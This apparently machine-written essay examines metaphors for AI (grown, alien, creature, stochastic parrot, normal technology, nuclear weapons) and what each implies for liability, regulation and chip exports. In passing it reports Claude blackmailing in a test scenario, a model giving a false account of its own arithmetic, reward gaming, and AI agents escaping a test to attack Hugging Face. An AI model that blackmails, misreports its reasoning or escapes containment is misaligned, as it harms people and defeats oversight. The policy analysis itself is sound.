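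People who describe AI as "grown" still disagree widely about how strict the rules should be. Amodei wanted "light-touch" laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and thought it too early to require them to use interpretability. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability time to catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. They disagree mostly about how much damage an uncontrolled model could do and how soon, which comparing AI to a plant can't settle.

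Critics worry that "grown" also gives the maker an excuse. A company might tell a court that it took care with the conditions and that nobody could have foreseen the result, which would present what Kroll calls "malpractice" as bad luck.

The excuse is weak in a negligence case. The injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm, but not that the company could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. A developer that tells the public its models grow in unpredictable ways has largely conceded that unpleasant surprises are foreseeable, and a court can then ask what the developer did about them.

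*Teaching Claude Why* suggests the kind of evidence that could matter in a legal claim. Anthropic trained Claude 4 to behave harmlessly almost entirely through conversations in which the model had no tools. This approach had worked for chatbots but not for agents, which can send emails and run programs. If a model trained this way caused harm as an agent, a claimant would want to know why its safety training was almost all chat.

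Design-defect claims are harder because many American courts expect the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A different training recipe could serve as that alternative, though a developer could argue that a grown model has no design to compare. *Teaching Claude Why* compares several recipes on the same model and reports how often each version misbehaved. The agents that Chen and colleagues used needed only about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small model with each new method. Testing an alternative on a frontier model would cost much more, and the claimant would still have to show that the alternative would have prevented their particular injury.

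American law also recognises manufacturing defects, where a product differs from what its maker intended. The maker can be liable for these even if it took every possible care. The doctrine is meant for the occasional faulty unit, such as one cracked bottle in a thousand. It fits poorly when a model breaks its developer's published rules, because every copy of the model has the same weights.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, as far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. It also offers a defence to producers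 who show that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers who describe their models as grown are likely to rely on that defence. Its success will depend partly on how good testing has become, since scientific knowledge could have revealed any fault that a standard test would have found.

Animal law gives a reason to doubt that growing something reduces responsibility for it. In common law countries, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully they built the cage. The main reason for this strict rule is that the keeper didn't design the tiger and can't predict its behavior. A legislator persuaded that AI is grown could reasonably conclude that developers should face more liability for it than car makers do for their cars.

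### The alien, the mask and the creature

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". In *Nexus* (2024) he argues that AI is becoming less artificial, in the sense that it depends less on human designs, and more alien, in the sense that it makes decisions and produces ideas in ways unlike ours. The "alien" metaphor therefore starts from much the same observation as the "grown" metaphor.

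AI researchers had already adopted a more lurid image. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a shoggoth, a huge shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. A second drawing showed it holding up a small smiley-face mask, which represented the training that makes a chatbot polite. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas lists the shoggoth under "alien" and lists "our creation" separately. Lovecraft's shoggoths are both alien and created. An older race made them as labourers, and they later rebelled.

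These images correctly convey that human-like output doesn't require human-like workings. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that an AI can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. It could likewise imitate friendliness without being friendly.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, for example, found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the answer and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. An official who believed that explanation would be wrong about what the model had done.

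Other findings make models look less strange. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah describes an artificial neuron that responds to pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had already found human brain cells that respond in the same way to a particular celebrity. Amodei reports that Claude plans ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry, as a human poet might. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a theory of why training "tends to create human-like AIs".

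That should not be very surprising, because the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Even their bad behaviour may come from that writing. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs usually do in science fiction. Some of the stories the researchers wrote as a remedy showed characters setting healthy boundaries and coping with self-criticism, which would be unlikely to help an alien mind.

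Their results give some support to the idea of a mask. Claude behaved better under its own name, and it also gave different answers when they asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. They took this difference to mean that the model does not fully identify with the character it has learned to play. But if they are right about the science fiction, the thing behind the mask is largely a collection of other human characters.

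"Alien" is therefore a reasonable warning against trusting a model's account of itself, but it poorly describes where the model comes from. It also suggests that AI arrived from outside, when it was made by particular companies that chose to make it, continue to profit from it, and can be summoned to a hearing.

### Clark's creature and Sacks's reply

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as both "grown" and a "creature" in a Berkeley speech he published in October 2025. He recalled being afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light is on and the creatures are real. He told the audience, "What we are dealing with is a real and mysterious creature," and said that people who call it just a machine want everyone to go back to sleep. Two years earlier, Sam Altman had told senators that GPT-4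 was "a tool, not a creature".

Clark's main evidence was that newer models increasingly act as if they know they are AI systems or are being tested. He compared this to a hammer coming off a production line and remarking that it is a hammer. But he said his policy views didn't depend on whether models are really self-aware. Either way, something complicated is happening inside them that developers can't fully explain or predict.

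With that concession, Clark's argument mostly no longer needs the creature metaphor. A creature has intentions, but his argument relies only on AI being complex and hard to predict, which is also true of the weather. His best example, the burning boat, had no intentions either. It was a simple program with a badly chosen score, and Clark says a language model pursuing a confusing reward is no different.

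Clark asked for modest policies. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products' effects on children and mental health, and publish what they know about misbehaving models. The journalist Ingram (2025) noted in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that Clark reached no firm conclusion about how close the danger was.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy", using fear to get rules that would suit it, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Sacks attacked Anthropic's motives but did not dispute that developers struggle to predict their models, and bad motives would not make that less true. It was still fair to ask about motives, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt.

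The exchange suggests that comparing AI to a creature did little to help Clark persuade Sacks, the official he most needed to win over. A request for companies to publish test results could have appealed to people who think of AI as a machine. Clark had already described the general problem in *Import AI 410*, an earlier issue of his newsletter, where he wrote that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that AI could end the world, and that this makes the work very difficult. But Sacks might have objected to any proposal from Anthropic, whatever it compared AI to.

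### What each image asks a government to do

Someone who thinks of AI as grown will want to know about the company growing it, and will naturally favor inspections, tests, records of the training process and liability for careless work. These policies all assume that development will continue and that a responsible company can do it better than an irresponsible one.

The alien metaphor suggests different policies because an alien has interests of its own that nobody chose to give it. One response is containment, which means keeping the system away from the internet, other computers and anyone it might persuade. Another is prohibition. In *Import AI 421*, Clark discusses a paper by MIRI's researchers on the technical tools that governments would need to slow or stop AI development. A government that expects an alien it can't control would see better testing as only a small improvement to a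 bad plan.

The same image can also lead people to ask what humans owe AI. If a model is a mind, it may be able to suffer, and confining or deleting it might be wrong. Amodei notes that developers' poor understanding of their models makes it harder to judge whether the models are sentient and deserve rights. Clark hoped to "make peace" with the creature as well as tame it. A government that sees AI as an "alien mind" could therefore decide to confine it or to grant it rights, and would need evidence about the model's inner life to choose between them.

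Some containment makes sense even if AI is not an alien mind. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria keeps them in sealed rooms and limits who can enter, though nobody thinks the bacteria intend to escape. The attacks on real computer systems in 2026 are a good reason to isolate AI agents during testing, whether the agents have their own goals or, like the boat, are only pursuing a badly chosen reward.

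## Does calling AI a stochastic parrot or a normal technology lead officials to dismiss it?

Two well-known descriptions make AI sound ordinary. A "stochastic parrot" produces language without understanding it, and a "normal technology" belongs with electricity and the internet. People who worry about frontier AI fear that either phrase will lead officials to decide the risks are imaginary. There is little evidence that this has happened, and the researchers who coined the phrases made many demands of their own.

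### The paper behind the parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major also worked. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", were AI ethics researchers at Google. Google reportedly fired both over the paper (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*), though it said Gebru had resigned.

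"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". According to the paper, people speak or write to convey something and have some idea of what their audience already knows, while a model trains on text alone and so gets the form of language without the meaning. Readers are so used to finding a person behind the words that they supply the meaning themselves, and they may then trust the text even though nobody is accountable for whether it is true.

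Most of the paper is about harms. Bender and her co-authors cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Google researchers later calculated that this estimate was 88 times too high for a company with data centres as efficient as Google's. Bender and her co-authors also argued that climate change harms people who are unlikely to benefit from the models, which doesn't depend on the figure. For example, rising seas threaten the Maldives, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

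The paper also criticised the training data. OpenAI had collected the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Another large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly about sex, which would have removed much harmless writing by gay and transgender people. Models trained on such data repeat its prejudices, and people may then publish the output, which ends up in the next model's training data.

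Fluent text can also mislead people directly. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Other dangers in the paper include extremists filling recruitment forums with fake supporters and users extracting personal information from a model's training data.

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues mostly advised researchers. They recommended considering a project's environmental impact and financial cost before starting, collecting only as much data as researchers can document, and asking the people a system might hurt what they need. They also suggested imagining that a project has failed and working out why, and looking for approaches that don't depend on ever larger models. They offered legislators little more than a question about whether watermarks or "policy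 approaches" could control the use of synthetic text. But they hardly dismissed the technology, warning that applications built to imitate people "bring risk of extreme harms".

### Three sentences and a die

A toy model shows what stitching words together by probability means. Suppose its entire training text is "The minister signed the treaty", "The minister signed the bill" and "The senate passed the bill". The program counts which word follows which. "The" appears six times:

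| Word after "the" | Times seen | Probability | Roll of a die |
|---|---|---|---|
| minister | 2 | 2/6 | 1 or 2 |
| bill | 2 | 2/6 | 3 or 4 |
| senate | 1 | 1/6 | 5 |
| treaty | 1 | 1/6 | 6 |

Every other word has only one possible successor, and "bill" and "treaty" end the sentence. The program starts with "the" and rolls a die each time it needs the word after "the". If it rolls a 5 and then a 6, it writes "The senate passed the treaty", which has a probability of 1/6 × 1/6, or about 3%. That sentence isn't in the training text. Costello suggested that a parrot shouldn't be able to produce anything new. Bender answered that "stochastic" means the program repeats its material at random according to the probabilities, rather than word for word. The new sentence is fluent, but nothing in the program represents what a treaty is or whether anyone passed one.

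The program also produces nonsense. Rolls of 1, 5 and 3 give "The minister signed the senate passed the bill", because the word it picks after the second "the" doesn't depend on how the sentence began. Counting longer sequences would help, but the table soon becomes impossible to fill. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five words, and almost none of them appear in any text. Models of this kind therefore usually stopped at about five words.

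A large language model represents each word as a long list of numbers instead of keeping such a table. Words used in similar ways get similar lists, so what the model learns about bills also helps it with budgets. It can use everything earlier in the document to choose the next word. Bender and her co-authors knew this and noted that such models could seem coherent over whole paragraphs.

Later training makes a bigger difference. If a grader marks "The senate passed the treaty" as wrong, the toy program can only make "treaty" less likely after every "the", which also spoils the correct sentence about the minister. A large model can learn to avoid "treaty" in one context and keep it in the other. If its developer rewards it for programs that run or proofs that pass a check, its probabilities come to reflect which outputs worked as well as how often words appeared together in the training text.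 "Haphazardly" is then no longer accurate, though "stochastic" still is, because the model picks each word by chance from a list of probabilities.

### What people mean by it now

People have since used "stochastic parrot" to make at least three claims: that language models don't understand anything, that there are firm limits to what they can do, and that governments should deal with present harms before speculative ones. Anyone can accept one of these without the others. The American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI word of the year for 2023. It has also become an insult, which Bender dislikes. She told Costello and colleagues that the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots presumably have inner lives.

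Bender still argues that chatbots do not understand language. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) compares them to ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that turned users' statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender holds that modern chatbots, though more complex, also only manipulate the form of language, and that users imagine the mind behind it.

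One reply is that people do much the same. Sam Altman tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender answers in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse others' phrases, but they do it because the phrases mean something to them and they have something to say.

There is better evidence against the paper's more specific statement that a model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that its activations contained a representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's predictions about which moves were legal. So a model can build some representation of a world from form alone. But a board of 64 squares is a very simple world, and the experiment didn't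 test whether a model means anything by its moves.

The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, doubts another part of the same sentence. In Salvaggio (2026), *🎯🦜*, he finds it hardest to accept that the text isn't grounded in a model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry tunes chatbots to please an imagined reader. He had already decided, in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, to move away from the parrot metaphor when describing systems of several agents, and he prefers "stochastic flocks".

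### Proofs that no parrot could have heard

The claim about limits has held up poorly. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). That problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar formulas that each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large grids. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

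A model can't have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. They also avoid the problem that worried Bender most, which is that readers see sense where there is none. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step and isn't affected by fluent prose. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, but that is a much smaller job than judging the proof.

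These examples were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. It also examined whether AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which might need less insight than a proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

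The 2021 paper said that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". That claim can be reconciled with this evidence, since a formal proof is about as pure a case of manipulating form as there is. But on that reading, the claim no longer sets a useful limit on what AI can do. An official who took it to mean that AI couldn't do advanced mathematics or find a way into a secure network would have been wrong, and nothing in the theory would have warned them.

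AI agents still have real limits, which vary by task. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models to users. Officials can learn much more about AI's limits from figures like these than from hearing it called a "parrot".

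The proofs don't settle whether the models understand mathematics. Before they appeared, Bender argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that people who credit a model with "reasoning" may be misdescribing a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words. A valid proof is compatible with that view, since a calculator can do long division correctly without understanding it. Others will say that anything able to prove the Riemann hypothesis understands it in every sense that matters. More proofs won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "understand" means. A regulator can usually leave the question open, because stealing a database does the same harm whether or not the software that took it understood anything.

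The proofs don't show which harms a government should tackle first either. That depends partly on values, and on who is harmed. Bender describes the poorly paid workers who label training data, and the politicians who use software to avoid responsibility. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would make decisions on public contracts. A better model would not make such a decision easier to appeal. More capable systems could also increase the demand for data centres. Gebru criticises the environmental damage data centres cause, and says they aren't really necessary, in Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. The proofs do remove one argument for waiting, which is that frontier systems can't do anything remarkable. The distinction between present and future harms has also become less clear, because the AI agents that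 broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were frontier systems already doing damage.

Ray and Guest (2026), who are sympathetic to the parrot metaphor, make a related complaint in *Contra Literacy-Laundering* that critics often use it to dismiss language models. In their view, the important question is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", not whether the models work. That argument doesn't assume any limit on what AI can do, so the 2026 results don't refute it.

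### AI as electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, intend the title of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. They are arguing against people, both hopeful and fearful, who treat AI as something like a separate species.

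Their prediction rests on how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the invention of a method from the products people build with it, the early adoption of those products, and the slower changes people make to take advantage of them. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. A high score at the first stage is weak evidence that the products are useful.

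Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the delay is electricity. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but American factories took about forty years to become much more productive. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, which required new buildings, skills and managers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous and institutions have good reason to move slowly.

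*AI as Normal Technology* bases its policy advice on the prediction that change will be gradual, which would give governments time to watch and adjust. Its last part recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, which requires better evidence on how people use AI and what goes wrong. It also makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means strengthening society's defences so that an attack or accident does less damage, whichever model is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to non-proliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would put more of the defence against phishing into email systems, which have data on where messages come from and where they go.

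The argument that AI is a normal technology isn't a case for leaving it alone. Electricity became one of the most heavily regulated parts of the economy, with wiring codes, inspectors, testing laboratories and commissions to control prices. A legal reviewer in Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. The reviewer also predicted that people would misread the label, and they soon did.

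Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that anyone converted by one model's release might not have understood the thesis, which is about how society absorbs AI over many years. Their position is consistent, but it also means that a brilliant model wouldn't count against the thesis. The proofs of 2026 belong to the invention stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of them. They call their worldview "almost tautological", and a policymaker might reasonably ask what evidence would change their minds.

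Their more recent work is easier to test. In a February 2026 paper with other researchers, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they proposed measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two agents might both get 90 out of 100 tasks right. If one always fails at the same ten, a company can give those to its staff, but if the other fails at a different ten every day, somebody has to check everything. If frontier agents stayed unreliable in this way, that would support the prediction of slow adoption, while rapid improvement in reliability would count against it.

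### Where the electricity comparison fails

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't an argument against it. The writer Scott Alexander had published an earlier reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and there are at least two serious difficulties with the comparison.

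Unlike the first electric generators, an AI model can speed up the development of its successor, because AI companies use their own models for research. It can do this before it has changed any factory or hospital. The slow spread of AI through the economy would then offer little protection, because the adoption that matters would happen inside a few companies that are keen on it. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026, half the October figure. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that experiments still take time and computing power, and that a model's success on short tasks needn't carry over to a whole research programme. Most of the disagreement depends on how much those bottlenecks will slow progress, which nobody yet knows.

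The other difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system in low-stakes settings before trusting it with anything important. Hospitals and airlines often do this, but a few careless users can cause a lot of harm with software that anyone can copy in minutes, whereas electricity needed wires to every building. Even the developers have not always been careful enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them.

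The case for resilience holds up fairly well against both objections, because better-defended networks are useful if AI progress is slow and more useful if it's fast. But the objections undermine the idea that governments can count on having decades to build these defenses.

### What officials have done with the phrases

There is little record of officials using "parrot", "autocomplete" or "normal technology" to argue against acting on frontier risks. The clearest example of this kind of argument comes from Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain who was then in charge of public affairs at Meta. He told the BBC in July 2023 that current models were "quite stupid" and that the existential warnings concerned systems that didn't exist. Meta had just released the weights of its Llama 2 model, so he had a commercial reason to play down the danger.

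David Sacks made a similar argument from the White House. Just after GPT-5 came out, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that the leading models had similar abilities and none had pulled ahead by improving itself. But Sacks was enthusiastic about AI and wanted America to dominate it. Vice President JD Vance was just as enthusiastic when he told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Both men opposed strict rules because they expected so much from AI, not because they thought it was a stochastic parrot.

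Calling AI "autocomplete" hasn't reliably led to inaction either. Altman used the comparison in his written testimony for the 2023 Senate hearing where he asked for licences.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has a better-documented role in arguments for regulation, though mostly among campaigners. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the parrot paper in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. This annoyed the paper's authors. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In a joint statement, the authors called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and make clear when media is synthetic. In a lecture that September, *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) followed the parrot argument with a call for regulation.

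Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also thought the letter distracted from rules and enforcement that were needed immediately. The group's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause on Training* mentions that the US Federal Trade Commission had already acted on hype in February 2023, when it warned companies not to make false claims about their AI products. The commission treated exaggeration as a reason to enforce the law. The fear of distraction has less support, since at least one experiment found that warnings about extinction don't reduce the public's concern about present harms.

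The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and requires companies to mark synthetic text and images so that software can detect them. Both rules resemble ideas in the 2021 paper. Copyright holders and people worried about disinformation were asking for the same things, so the resemblance doesn't show that the paper influenced the rules.

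"Normal technology" has reached people closer to policy, but the evidence is mostly about what they heard rather than what they did. Kapoor warned against speculative AI policy on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. A course at Aalborg University teaches that Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. This division is too simple, because a government could adapt its product safety law for most AI and still create a new body for the few models that can break into computer networks.

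Officials rarely say which description of AI persuaded them, so these phrases may have influenced them in private even if the public record shows little evidence of it. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did explain its reasoning in its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It also asked the government to develop mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

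## How far is AI like nuclear weapons?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons want officials to take AI more seriously. The comparison fits fairly well on the possible scale of harm and the rivalry between states. It is a less reliable guide to policy, because AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make some nuclear policies much less effective for AI but barely affect others.

### What the two have in common

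The best-known version of the comparison dates from May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The statement compares only how much the risks matter, so someone could sign it while believing that AI and nuclear war are dangerous in quite different ways. Elon Musk made a stronger comparison, saying AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

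Both technologies are also dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and military applications. Fission, for example, is used in both power plants and bombs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* quotes Bill Gates, who in 2019 described AI and nuclear technology as rare cases "that are both promising and dangerous". Rivalry makes the danger harder to manage, because a government that fears its opponent will develop the technology first has a reason to hurry even if it thinks hurrying is unsafe.

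Some of the first warnings about both nuclear weapons and AI came from scientists in the field. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. In November 1945, Manhattan Project scientists founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes lessons for AI. But Szilard had firmer grounds for his prediction than researchers who warn that AI could cause human extinction, because he could rely on a measurement and they have no comparable one. By 1939 physicists could measure how many neutrons each fission released, and a figure well above one meant that a chain reaction might be possible.

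Elected politicians have since taken up the comparison. On 20 September 2026, JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, urged Congress to regulate AI and called it "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" (ABC News, *Gov. Pritzker*, 2026). Ten days later, in *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (2026), he cited the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example for AI and called for talks with adversaries as well as allies.

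The AI law Pritzker had signed in July is much more modest. It requires companies to undergo annual outside audits and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is closer to how governments regulate banks than how they control nuclear weapons. He also told ABC that he didn't support Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, because AI already exists. But nuclear weapons also existed before the 1968 treaty, which mainly tried to stop more countries from getting them. Pritzker seems to have used the comparison to convey urgency rather than as a model for most of his policies.

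The comparison can also mislead people about how the harm would arrive. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

### What researchers have borrowed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, engage explicitly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

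The studies fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a technology, including whether secrecy works. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would probably be too close behind to leave time for it.

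Other studies deal with strategy between states, and most reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is not a particular weapon. In one model that combines features of arms races and patent races, investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are a particular worry in this model.

The other two areas are international institutions, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency is a frequent model, and domestic safety regulation. Work on domestic regulation, which Hatz describes as quite optimistic, draws more on nuclear power stations than on weapons. For example, some countries make nuclear plant operators liable for accidents, cap that liability and require insurance, and one study considers similar rules for AI catastrophes.

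Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not very similar. The analogy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave, and warnings about policies that failed or that wouldn't work for AI. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. Even differences between the technologies can provide warnings, since working out why nuclear inspection would fail for software teaches something about software.

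This is a good answer to critics who think listing differences refutes the analogy, but it is weaker evidence that the analogy improves anyone's judgment. All 43 works came from people who had chosen to learn from the nuclear case, and the review doesn't compare them with similar researchers who studied aviation or medicine instead. The scholars also had room to explain the analogy's limits, but a senator who is told in a ten-second answer that AI is "like nuclear weapons" won't hear those limits.

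### Selling chips to a rival

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the comparison against President Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei called the decision crazy and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 20 January 2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a longer version of the remark, in which he added a joke about boasting that "Boeing made the casings".

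The policy behind the remark is non-proliferation applied to chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Companies in the United States and allied countries design and make the best ones, so a government that blocks their sale can hope to slow a rival's development of such models. Amodei argued that America is "many years ahead" of China at making chips and would be giving that lead away by selling them.

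An H200 chip is a poor match for a nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon is a finished device with one purpose, and a single one can destroy a city. A single H200 is fairly harmless, and its buyer may want it to run a shopping assistant. Equipment for making nuclear fuel would be a closer match, because it can serve a power station or a weapons programme. The difference between chips and bombs helps the case for export controls. Because a rival needs chips in such large numbers, the controls may still work if a few hundred get through, whereas a non-proliferation policy has failed if it lets one bomb through.

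The 25% share suggests that the White House saw the chips quite differently from Amodei, since no government would take a commission on sales of nuclear warheads. Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei was criticising one of his own backers, but export controls also help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors.

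Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling chips to China strengthens American national security (Bolt, 2026, *Jensen Huang Backs Selling Chips to China*). That argument would be absurd if chips were like warheads, so Huang and Amodei disagree about much more than wording. In September 2026 Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Only weeks earlier, he had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

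Some senators are closer to Amodei's view. At a hearing in early December, Bernie Moreno made the case for control without mentioning a bomb, telling Huang that Nvidia's chips could be weaponised to kill Americans. *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’* (Gioino, 2026) reports the accusation that Huang treats the chips with less care than a packaged peanut butter sandwich.

The better objections are about whether the controls work. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that they push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so build up the rival Washington fears. Mueller cites a $47 billion fund for chip production that China launched in 2024, and Beijing's efforts to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's products. But China created its first big chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, so it probably wanted its own industry anyway,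 though the controls may have made it move faster.

Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported Amodei's comparison alongside the view of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that Chinese AI was only months behind. Both men could be right, since a country can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in the models it trains on them. But Hassabis's estimate suggests that chip controls gain less time than "nuclear weapons to North Korea" implies. The value of a few months' lead depends on how the leading country uses it.

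A policy of denial could also provoke an attack. The technology analyst Ben Thompson warns that China might neutralise TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, rather than accept permanent inferiority in AI (summarised in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson*, 2026). Some strategists, however, think the threat of this kind of sabotage could keep the peace.

### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

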